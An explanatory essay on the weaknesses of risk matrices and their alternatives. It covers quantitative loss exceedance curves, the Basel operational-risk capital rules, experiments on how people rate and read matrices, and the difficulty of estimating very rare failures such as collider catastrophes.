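Adding ranks is easier to defend when the scales are logarithmic. Krisper describes the scales in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, this way. The standard adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, but the boundaries between ranks still matter. A total of 10 puts a component in the strictest class, and a total of 9 puts it in the next one down, which Krisper says can halve the development effort. Exposure rank 2 is for situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and rank 3 is for those that an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation that arises eight times a year could go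 in either rank, and the choice may determine how much the company has to spend on development.

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who sells training in quantitative methods, extends the criticism to nearly all risk scoring. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises Hubbard's book *The Failure of Risk Management*, which calls the scoring methods in major standards "borderline or worthless". Hubbard says these methods don't account for the biases of the people who assign the scores, and then add further errors. For example, he found that 75% of the answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4, so moving one answer by one point can greatly change a hazard's priority. He thinks managers may do better with unaided judgement.

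Hubbard does accept scoring methods that use real measurements and have been checked against results. He cites research by Robyn Dawes, which found that simple weighted scores beat clinicians' intuition, even when the weights themselves came from intuition. People can pick out the factors that matter but are bad at combining them. Hubbard's main complaint, then, is that nobody has tested the usual scores, and it applies equally to any untested replacement.

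### From ranges to a loss exceedance curve

Hubbard and Krisper both want organisations to estimate real quantities and carry the uncertainty through the calculation. For a chemical plant, the method works like this:

1. People who know the plant estimate the probability of each accident in the coming year. They also give a range for the loss that they are 90% sure contains the true figure. Most people make such ranges too narrow, so they first practise on questions with known answers until about nine in ten of their ranges contain the answer.
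2. An analyst turns each range into a probability distribution. Losses usually need a lopsided one, in which a very large loss is unlikely but possible.
3. A computer simulates a year. It decides at random whether each accident happens, draws a loss for each one that does, and adds up the losses. It repeats this thousands of times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation.
4. The analyst counts the share of simulated years in which the total exceeds $1 million, $5 million and so on. A graph of these shares is a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability of exceeding each size of loss.
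5. Managers state the highest probability they will tolerate for each size of loss, preferably before they see the curve. Where the curve is above their limit, the company has to reduce the risk, insure against it or openly raise the limit.

Suppose the plant has a compressor with a 50% chance of breaking down in a year, and the estimators are 90% sure that a breakdown would cost between $1 million and $3.5 million. The plant also has a solvent store with a one-in-80 chance of a fire in a year, and they are 90% sure that a fire would cost between $10 million and $250 million. If both losses follow a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for skewed losses, each hazard has an expected loss of almost exactly $1 million a year.

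The plant's grid with tenfold steps can't separate them either. The breakdown is in row 5 and column 3 and the fire is in row 4 and column 4, so both have a sum of 8 and are red. Their exceedance probabilities are very different:

| Loss in a year | Compressor breakdown | Solvent fire | Company's limit for all losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than $1 million | 47.5% | 1.25% | 60% |
| More than $5 million | 0.25% | 1.24% | 5% |
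| More than $10 million | under 0.001% | 1.19% | 2% |
| More than $100 million | effectively zero | 0.30% | 0.1% |

The company easily meets its first three limits. It fails the last one, entirely because of the fire, whose chance of costing more than $100 million is three times what the managers will tolerate.

This changes which remedy the company should buy. Suppose a spare compressor costs $300,000 a year and prevents 80% of breakdowns, which saves about $800,000 a year on average. A foam system for the solvent store costs the same and prevents two thirds of fires, which saves about $670,000. The compressor is the better investment by expected loss, but only the foam system reduces the chance of losing more than $100 million to 0.1%. If the managers can afford only one, they must choose between the larger average saving and the limit they set.

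Unlike a risk matrix, a simulation can include causes that hazards share, such as a power failure that stops the compressor and disables the fire pumps.

The calculation can be simple enough to do by hand. The estimates imply a 24% chance that a fire would cost more than $100 million, and 24% of 1.25% is 0.30%. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when practitioners asked Bratvold about alternatives to the matrix, he too said there was no need for over-sophisticated Monte Carlo analysis. They objected that matrices are good communication tools despite their flaws. He replied that matrices lead to "the wrong conversation" and asked why simplicity should be the goal for something so important.

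But the curve is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If the estimators had put the top of their range for the fire at $500 million instead of $250 million, the chance of losing more than $500 million in a year would rise from about one in 8,600 to one in 1,600. Simulating more years reduces the random noise in the results, but it would not help the company choose between $250 million and $500 million as the top of the range.

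### Evidence that numbers improve decisions

Most of the evidence above shows that matrices are flawed, which doesn't establish that numerical estimates work better. Thomas and colleagues argue that the burden of proof is on people who recommend matrices, and that a critic can reject the matrix without offering an alternative, just as someone could have rejected bloodletting without knowing a better treatment. This is fair as criticism, but a company that has to rank its hazards still needs some method, even if it is only discussion.

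Thomas and colleagues prefer decision analysis to the matrix, and say it rests on 250 years of scientific thought and testing. They cite textbooks and applications, including an analysis of the heat-resistant tiles on the space shuttle. They do not compare the decisions of companies that use decision analysis with those of companies that use matrices. They concede that a matrix may be better than nothing if it makes people discuss their risks.

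Dawes's work is closer to a real test because he compared arithmetic with judgement and checked both against outcomes. But his results support simple scores at least as much as simulations. Clinicians and weather forecasters also tend to learn whether they were right much sooner than people estimating risks at a chemical plant.

Krisper admits that slow feedback is also a problem for quantitative methods, because the assessors may have left the company by the time the event happens. He was developing a quantitative tool for cybersecurity and planned to release it once there was enough evidence that its mathematics was correct.

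Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a method works. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Hubbard said new research showed that even completely ineffective methods can have a strong placebo effect, convincing users that they work. He was warning about scoring methods, but a manager could just as easily feel reassured by a simulation with 100,000 runs.

### The banks' attempt to model rare losses

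Banks have tried the numerical approach on a large scale. Their regulators require them to hold capital against operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The term became popular after 1995, when a trader bankrupted Barings, a British bank, with bets on Asian markets that he had hidden from management.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced the advanced measurement approach (AMA) in 2004. It let banks calculate this capital with their own models. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes the most common kind of model. A bank divided its losses among up to 56 categories, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven types of event. It modelled how many losses each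 category would have in a year and how large they would be, then added up the losses across categories. It had to hold enough capital to cover the total annual loss that it had only a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding (the 99.9% level).

The bank does the same calculation as the chemical plant. It reads one point off its loss exceedance curve, at a probability of 0.1%, which is also the plant's limit for the probability of losses above $100 million.

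In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the approach, mainly because the models were inherently complex and banks' modelling practices varied so widely that nobody could compare the results (*Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk*, 2016). The Committee said this had made capital calculations more variable and eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios. When it published the final rules in December 2017, it could also point to the financial crisis. According to PwC's *Operational risk* (2018), some firms' capital had not covered their operational losses, and the crisis had shown how difficult these losses were to estimate with internal models.

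The older, simpler formulas, which based capital requirements on a bank's gross income, had also done badly. Those requirements stayed level or even fell while operational losses became more frequent and severe. The crisis is therefore stronger evidence that operational losses are hard to predict than that models predict them worse than formulas do.

The Basel Committee replaced the models with a formula, not a matrix, and the new rule has been in force internationally since January 2023. A bank takes a measure of its size and activity from its financial statements and multiplies it by fixed coefficients. The formula then adjusts the result for the bank's past losses, using a figure equal to 15 times its average annual loss over the previous ten years. For example, if the first calculation gives €300 million and the bank has lost an average of €20 million a year, the two figures are equal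 and the bank needs €300 million of capital. If it has lost an average of €30 million a year, it needs more.

National regulators can leave out the loss history. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists Australia as having done so and Canada as including it. An Australian bank that halves its operational losses therefore gets no reduction in its capital requirement under the formula.

### The modellers' reply

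Supporters of the models argue that the Committee should have standardised them instead of scrapping them. Hinchliffe, in *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, blames the approach's failure on regulators as well as banks. Practitioners quoted in Risk.net's *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* called the withdrawal "tantrum-like" and said the evidence did not support it.

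Peters and colleagues tested the formula the Committee proposed in 2016 by simulating 1,000 years of losses for banks whose underlying risk never changed. They found that a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next, purely because of which losses happened to occur. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, also found that the formula did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risks.

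The final rule differs from that proposal, but one large loss can still have a big effect where regulators count the loss history. A €200 million loss adds €20 million to the ten-year average and so €300 million to the figure for past losses. That amount stays in the figure for ten years and then drops out, whether or not the bank has fixed the cause.

However, a table in the same paper by Peters and colleagues shows how fragile the 99.9% figure is. Their simulated banks have about 1,000 losses a year, of which about ten come from a distribution with a very long tail. The parameter σ sets the length of that tail. The table shows the effect of a small change in σ:

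| Simulated bank | Average annual loss, σ = 2.5 | Average annual loss, σ = 2.8 | 99.9% loss, σ = 2.5 | 99.9% loss, σ = 2.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | €15 million | €21 million | €260 million | €772 million |
| Medium | €136 million | €181 million | €1,841 million | €5,457 million |
| Large | €769 million | €1,101 million | €14,610 million | €41,975 million |

The average loss rises by less than half, but the 99.9% loss roughly triples. A bank would struggle to tell from its own records which case applied. Ten years of data would contain about 100 of the large losses, for which the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.18 in the estimate of σ, and the two cases differ in σ by only 0.3. Two competent teams with the same data could therefore calculate very different capital requirements, even if they agreed on the type of distribution.

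Some of the Committee's reasons are specific to banking. Regulators have to compare one bank with another, and a bank saves money if its model gives a low figure. A chemical company that uses a model only to choose between a compressor and a foam system has less need to compare its results with other companies' and less reason to cheat. Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that many banks also planned to keep their models after the change for use in Pillar 2, the part of the rules in which supervisors review a bank's own assessment of its risks.

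Estimates of rare, large losses are unreliable for everyone, but especially for the chemical company, which has probably never had a solvent fire. Its estimate of a 0.30% chance of losing more than $100 million could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The company already meets its limit if the true chance is 0.10%, but if it is 0.90%, the risk is nine times the limit.

The company can still use these numbers to decide whether to buy the foam system, which costs $300,000 a year. The system would save about $220,000 a year on average if fires are three times rarer than the estimate, and about $2 million if they are three times more common. Across that range, buying it would lose the company at most about $80,000 a year on average, while going without it could lose about $1.7 million. The company should probably buy the system before anyone settles how likely the fire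 is.

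## Whether people fill in and read the grid reliably

Whether they use a simulation or a grid, the engineers at the chemical plant have to judge how often the solvent store will catch fire. The grid needs only a rough judgement, which its supporters hope people can make more consistently. A manager who may never have met them then has to read the result. The engineers can rate a hazard badly, and the manager can misread a good rating, so the two steps need separate tests.

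### Three photographs of a drop

Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied how people rate hazards in public leisure and travel. Students used a five-by-five matrix to score three photographs of public places with unprotected edges, where a fall could kill someone, according to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022). Ball and Watt found that different assessors may give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the scatter remained high even after lengthy reflection and learning.

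Suppose one of the photographs shows an unfenced quay. One student pictures a drowning but thinks it would almost never happen, so she chooses severity 5 and likelihood 1. Another pictures a sprained wrist and chooses severity 2 and likelihood 4. A third pictures crowds leaving a pub on a Saturday night and chooses severity 5 and likelihood 4. None of them has misread the photograph, but multiplying severity by likelihood gives scores of 5, 8 and 20.

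Ball and Watt attribute the disagreement to different worldviews, beliefs, and psychological and social factors that people seldom acknowledge. At the quay, one student may think that adults should watch their step, and another that the council should have built a railing. This kind of disagreement is hard to fix. Averaging ratings works when the raters make independent mistakes about the same quantity, but if they disagree about whose fault a fall would be, the average is only a compromise between their views.

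Julian Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar ratings when the entries and definitions are clear. The photographs are a partial test of this, and the result counts against his view. But the students had only basic instruction in using a matrix and no specific training in judging likelihood or severity, so he could fairly reply that trained assessors would agree more often. People may also disagree less about a pump seal than about a public footpath, which raises questions of personal freedom.

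Two raters at different hospitals may agree on the row and the column but still get different colours. Jensen and colleagues give figures from a survey of English hospitals by Kaya, Ward and Clarkson. Ninety-nine hospitals had a five-by-five matrix and multiplied the row and column numbers, but they divided the scores into colours differently, which resulted in 28 different matrices. Seventy of these hospitals had four colour bands, 23 had three and six had five.

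### What the words on the axes mean

Some of the scatter may come from the words that label the rows and columns. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a well-known example in which intelligence analysts took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. The chemical plant's grid would not show this fourfold difference in expected loss, because its top row covers everything from one in ten to certainty. Words for rare events leave more room for disagreement, since the probability one engineer means by "remote" could easily be a hundred times what another means.

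Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, asked 100 students of engineering or occupational safety to rate words and phrases that appear in books and standards, 16 each for severity, likelihood and extent of exposure. The students marked each one on a scale that the researchers read as 0 to 100.

For severity, the standard deviations (a measure of how far individual answers lie from the average) ranged from 7 to 22 points. In a grid with five equal columns, each column covers 20 points of that scale. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 15% of people are more than half a column away from the average when the standard deviation is 7, and about 62% are when it is 20. A company that labels a column with a word people rate very differently can therefore expect many of its staff to have a neighbouring column in mind.

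The students disagreed most about the likelihood phrase "almost incredible". Their marks on the scale had a standard deviation of 31, compared with about 29 if they had marked it at random. Some may have taken the phrase to mean "hardly believable" and others "amazing". It is only one of 16 phrases, but it presumably belongs in the bottom row, where a designer would put the rarest catastrophes.

The students also disagreed a lot about "weekly", "monthly" and "annually". These words already have clear meanings, so the disagreement must be about how bad a given frequency is, such as whether weekly exposure to a hazard counts as a lot, and exact definitions don't settle that.

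These figures probably make agreement look better than it is, because Jensen and Hansen removed 16 of the 100 booklets before calculating them. They removed a booklet if the student had given more than eight unreasonable answers, such as a mark below 70 for a word that should score very high. Thirteen of the 16 students said English was not their first language, compared with at most two of the 84 who remained. Removing them made sense for the study's purpose, which was to find sets of words with evenly spaced averages, but a factory can't remove people who would answer this way from its risk assessment team.

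Jensen and colleagues repeated the survey with people who had at least two years of experience related to occupational safety. They confirmed the recommended words for severity, likelihood and exposure with minor changes, and recommended better words for probability. This suggests that experienced people and students interpret most terms similarly on average, but we can't infer much from this about whether any two of them would agree. Defining the rows with numerical ranges, as Primatech advises, avoids the need to interpret words, although people still have to choose the right range.

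### Ratings that drift towards the middle

People's ratings may err in a consistent direction as well as scatter at random. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people distort probabilities and values in systematic ways. *Risk matrix input data biases* (Smith, Siefert and Drain, 2009) looked for such distortions in risk matrices that companies had filled in, and found evidence that raters moved likelihoods towards the centre of the scale and systematically raised consequence ratings.

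*Risk matrices* (Pickering, 2010), a review for workplace safety, offers explanations for both patterns. People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and they generally avoid the highest and lowest options on a likelihood scale. They also exaggerate losses, particularly if they have a personal interest in the outcome.

If the engineers of the imaginary transport aircraft avoid the bottom row of the MIL-STD-882C grid, the wing crack moves from Improbable to Remote and its rating rises from MEDIUM to HIGH. If they avoid the top row, the door frame moves from Frequent to Probable and its rating falls from MEDIUM to LOW. The door frame has the larger expected loss, so the bias makes the ranking worse. It also sends the wing crack to a more senior official, which many people would consider a good result. If the engineers then exaggerate the severity of the bruises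 by one column, the two mistakes cancel out and the door frame returns to MEDIUM.

The evidence from company matrices is weaker than it looks, though, because ratings could cluster in the middle of the likelihood scale without any bias. Companies may already have fixed the most frequent hazards and may never have thought of the rarest ones. To tell whether the ratings are biased, researchers would also need to know the true frequency of each hazard.

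Raters can also have a reason to score a hazard too low. Pickering describes "reverse engineering", in which someone decides what score a hazard should have and then adjusts the likelihood or consequence until the matrix produces it. An engineer who wants to avoid a delay could lower the score this way, offsetting any natural tendency to overrate a rare catastrophe. Someone reading the log afterwards couldn't tell which influence was stronger.

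Pickering suggests spending less time on ratings and more on remedies. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has published guidance that goes straight from identifying a hazard to deciding what to do about it, without an assessment. Swedish guidance from the 1980s encouraged detailed assessment only when a remedy wasn't immediately apparent or a first investigation wasn't enough. This is sensible for the door frame, since a team could pad it in less time than it would take to agree on a row. It doesn't help much with the wing crack, because the possible remedies are expensive and the team has to decide whether the risk justifies them.

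### Marking a range instead of a cell

If people disagree about which cell to choose, perhaps they shouldn't have to choose one. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, tested this idea by having healthcare professionals assess identical scenarios with a traditional matrix and with a graphical method that shows uncertainty as a two-dimensional interval, much like Duijm's proposed box.

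The graphical method gave systematically different results, especially for probability. Results also differed by occupation and experience of infrastructure, which fits the finding that ratings depend on the rater.

Kutej and colleagues suggest that showing uncertainty explicitly may make assessments more transparent and nuanced. This is plausible, because a nurse who thinks a ventilator fault could happen anywhere between once a year and once in 30 years can record that range, whereas on a traditional matrix she would have to pick one row. But the difference between the two sets of results doesn't show which set is closer to the truth. Testing that would require scenarios with known frequencies. The study is better evidence that the form affects the answer, which is a problem for anyone who treats a rating as a measurement.

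### Reading a finished matrix

The best evidence on readers comes from Sutherland and colleagues, who ran two online experiments with members of the British public. They modelled their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats such as floods and pandemics. The matrices had five levels of likelihood, from less than 0.2% to more than 25%, with each boundary five times the one below it, and five levels of impact, from "limited" to "catastrophic".

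In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw information about imaginary flood risks in one of four forms: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells were larger towards the high end of each axis, or a short paragraph of text. Each display showed only one or two risks, labelled A and B. Participants answered eight easy questions, such as how likely risk A was, and 18 harder ones that involved comparing risks.

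| Form | Easy questions (out of 8) | Comparisons (out of 18) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard matrix | 6.80 | 7.60 |
| Square cells | 6.71 | 7.20 |
| Growing cells | 6.82 | 7.75 |
| Text | 6.48 | 7.21 |

Most people could find a risk on the grid and say which row it was in, but they got fewer than half of the comparisons right. The standard matrix was not significantly better than text. The matrix with growing cells was significantly better than text, but only by about half a question.

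The comparisons were hard because the steps on the axes are unequal. Suppose new flood defences move risk A from likelihood level 5 to level 4, and risk B from level 2 to level 1. The likelihood of risk A falls from more than 25% to between 5% and 25%, while the likelihood of risk B was at most 1% to begin with. A reader who counts cells will think the two improvements are equal, because each risk has moved by one cell.

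Experts make similar mistakes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes. This is a problem for people who want to fix the matrix by making each step a tenfold increase, because readers can misjudge how much the risks differ even when the grid ranks them correctly.

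### Changing the numbers on the axes

The second experiment tested a simple remedy on 1,273 new participants. Half of the displays numbered the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half numbered them 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. In both cases the researchers told people that each level was five times greater than the one before. They also varied whether the explanation of the levels was in a separate key or on the axes themselves (for text, in the sentences). These are the average scores out of 18:

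| Labels | Explanation | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels that ran to 625 raised the average from 7.61 to 10.39 across all the displays, including text. Those labels made it easier to answer questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another. When the researchers left those questions out, the benefit was smaller but still substantial.

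The grid itself made much less difference. With the better labels and a separate key, people who read text scored slightly higher than people who used a standard matrix (10.91 versus 10.32). People who read text did worse when the explanation was built into the sentences, perhaps because the sentences became long and dense. But when the researchers included the easy questions, people who used either kind of matrix outscored those who read text by a little over one question out of 24.

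*Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a poster about the research by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports about 7 correct answers out of 18 for an ordinary matrix and 11 for their improved one, with the new labels and growing cells. They say the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used a matrix of this shape. Most of the improvement comes from the labels. In the table, changing only the labels on a standard matrix adds 2.72 correct answers, moving the explanation onto the axes adds another 0.54, and making the cells grow adds 0.19. A company could get most of the benefit by printing different numbers on its existing grid.

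The new labels may help because they make it valid to multiply likelihood by impact, which is a common practice. If one risk has likelihood level 4 and impact level 2, and another has level 3 for both, many users would multiply the levels, get 8 and 9, and rank the second risk higher. But the two risks are equal if each step up a level is a fivefold increase, and multiplying the new labels correctly gives 625 for both (125 × 5 and 25 × 25).

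That condition is easy to meet for likelihood but hard for impact. The National Risk Register's impact scale is ordinal, so labelling "limited" 1 and "catastrophic" 625 implies a ratio that nobody has measured. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers could make a rough assessment look more precise than it is, but argue that vague words are the greater danger. They are probably right about likelihood, but the impact labels are safe only if someone has decided that a catastrophic flood is about 625 times as bad as a limited one.

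More participants preferred the old labels, from 1 to 5, than the improved ones (42% against 35%), and the rest had no preference. People who had used the improved labels during the experiment were about as likely to prefer them as the old ones, so a few minutes of practice may be enough to overcome the preference for the old labels. Other studies that the researchers cite generally found no link between the format people preferred and how well they understood the risks, so preference is a poor guide to which labels to use.

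### A preference for reducing severity

Sutherland and colleagues also asked people whether they would spend a local government's money on moving a flood risk one cell down in likelihood or one cell across in impact, at the same cost. If each step cuts likelihood or impact fivefold, the two options reduce expected loss equally, so people who care only about expected loss should have no preference.

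In the first experiment, participants slightly preferred reducing impact to reducing likelihood. On a scale from −1 (always likelihood) to 1 (always impact), the average was 0.09, so they chose impact about 55% of the time. The shape of the matrix made no difference, and the preference appeared again in the second experiment. The preference may be a mistake, or people may reasonably dislike a large flood more than its expected loss implies, as Wall's small firm dreads losing $1 million. Either way, the effect is too small to matter much compared with the errors in reading the scale.

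### Colours and the pull of a boundary

Colour makes a matrix quick to read, but it also creates borders that don't exist in the risks themselves. Sutherland and Protopopescu report experiments in which people's decisions were biased towards moving a risk from one colour to another. They tested ordinary matrices, with one colour per cell, and an alternative design in which a cell could contain two colours. They measured the bias by asking people to choose between options and to say what they would pay.

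The chemical plant's grid shows why this could be expensive. Suppose the company can make either of two accidents ten times rarer for the same money. The first is in row 3 and column 5, and has an expected loss of about $1 million a year. The improvement would move it from red to yellow and save $900,000 a year. The second is in row 5 and column 4, and has an expected loss of about $10 million a year. The improvement would save $9 million a year, but the accident would still be red. A manager who wants a colour change would pick the first accident and give up $8.1 million a year.

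Highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias, though one might expect them to look past the colours to the numbers. This is a bad sign for organisations because, as Sutherland and Protopopescu point out, these are the people most likely to use a risk matrix. The evidence is preliminary, and a bias that appears when two options are similar may disappear when one is clearly better, as it is at the chemical plant.

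The poster advises people to leave colour out when they want to inform readers and not persuade them. That advice suits a public risk register, but it is harder to follow where the colour determines who must sign for a hazard, as in MIL-STD-882C. A programme manager who spends money to move a hazard from HIGH to MEDIUM under that standard is responding sensibly to the rules. Printing the grid in black and white would not remove the incentive, because the border between the two categories would still be there.

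### The people and risks that nobody has tested

In 2022 Jensen and colleagues found only four empirical studies of risk matrices, in a large literature based on reasoning, experience and expert opinion. Two of the four examined how health organisations manage risk, and the other two were the surveys of students by Ball and Watt and by Jensen and Hansen. The count is too low because it leaves out the work on company matrices and the flood experiments, but it shows roughly how little this common tool has been tested.

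The participants in the rating and reading experiments were mainly students, members of the public and healthcare workers. Working safety engineers could do better, since they know their equipment and use the same grid every week. In the second flood experiment, 359 of 1,260 people said they were used to risk matrices, and they did comparatively well with the standard one. In the first flood experiment, format made no detectable difference to people with experience, though there may have been too few of them to detect one. A company that relabels its grid should therefore probably retrain its engineers first, as Sutherland and colleagues suggest.

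The flood experiments also used probabilities far higher than those of rare catastrophic failures. Their lowest category was "less than 0.2%", and a one-in-a-million wing failure is 2,000 times less likely than 0.2%. The labels that worked so well would become unwieldy at such probabilities. The transport aircraft needs nine tenfold rows, with labels running from 1 to 100 million, and few people have a feeling for the difference between 10 million and 100 million. Powers of ten may not help, because engineering students in another study had particular trouble with negative exponents such as 10⁻⁴.

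The flood participants also had nothing at stake, since no real town depended on their choices. They received £1.40 or £2.20 for an anonymous online survey that took most of them more than 20 minutes. They didn't face the kind of pressure an engineer does when rating a hazard HIGH may delay a delivery and annoy a manager.

A better test would give working engineers the hazard log of an old fleet whose later accident record only the researchers know. Some engineers would rate the hazards on a grid, others would give numerical ranges, and the researchers would compare both with what happened. This could work well for winch injuries, where a large fleet might have dozens of cases, but not for the wing crack.

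## Failures too rare to count

Nobody can check the wing crack's rating against accident records, because wings almost never come off. Simple arithmetic gives the amount of experience needed to confirm a very low estimate.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials, and it has not happened in any of them. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, we can rule out any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

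A fleet that has made 100,000 flights without losing a wing supports only a claim that the rate of wing loss is below one in 33,000 flights. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million would take three million flights without a loss.

A common requirement for critical systems on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting a claim that a system meets this requirement takes three billion failure-free hours, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement is not absurd, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

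Their figure implies about 100 million flight hours for the whole fleet. Even if every aircraft retired without a failure, the record would only support a failure rate below three in 100 million hours. That limit is 30 times the required rate, so the fleet's entire service record could not confirm that the aircraft had been safe enough.

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if a system has run for a given time without failing, someone with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, must therefore already expect that reliability before the test starts. A developer's good record adds little, because even if its methods have produced ten ultra-reliable products out of ten, the same reasoning gives only an 11/12 chance that the next one will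 be ultra-reliable.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies are tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

They also looked for shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from six real programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Another is to run the tests faster than real time. This could work for a system that receives one input a month. At a tenth of a second per input, a team could test it in 16 days. But a flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing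 it at that speed would save no time.

These results don't rule out every useful reliability estimate. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having set a general limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands, and noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is about the test equipment, which may miss a wrong answer.

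Meanwhile, the targets had become stricter. The computer protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of no more than one in ten million demands. Twenty years later, the target for a proposed British reactor was one in a billion.

Some engineers conclude that nobody should assign probabilities to design faults, because the numbers waste money and encourage self-delusion. They would rather insist on better engineering practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which practices are better are disagreeing about which ones make accidents less probable, so they are still judging probabilities without writing them down.

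### When the analysis itself is wrong

If a probability is too small to count, it has to come from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this as a formula. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe *X* if the report's argument *A* is sound. In one example, a report puts this probability at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in 100 instead, the possibility of a flaw contributes one in 100,000,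 and the report's one in a billion hardly affects the total.

Here is the same calculation for the imaginary transport aircraft's wing crack, with its estimated one-in-a-million chance over the life of the aircraft:

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Chance of wing failure if it is | Overall chance | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Not applicable | 1 in a million | $300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | $600 |
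| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 11 in a million | $3,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 101 in a million | $30,300 |

Any of the last three rows would move the crack from Improbable to Remote and raise its rating from MEDIUM to HIGH. In the last row, the crack's expected loss is also larger than the door frame's $10,000.

Flaws are fairly common, even in published research and hospital care. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time when they give drugs, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

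A flaw can be in the calculation, in the model or in the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. Checking the calculation would catch only the first kind of mistake.

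### The particle colliders

The main test case is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One concern about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States was "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential analysis put this risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument has about 30 steps, so if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

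The analysis relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this flaw and corrected for it after the collider had been running for five years.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would cause a black-hole disaster. When the estimate is that low, almost all the risk comes from the chance that the physicists are wrong.

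Ord and colleagues ask what we would have to believe to accept this risk. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, a possible flaw in the argument may add at most 1.5 in ten million to the probability of disaster. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality is unsound, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it unwise to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument for it.

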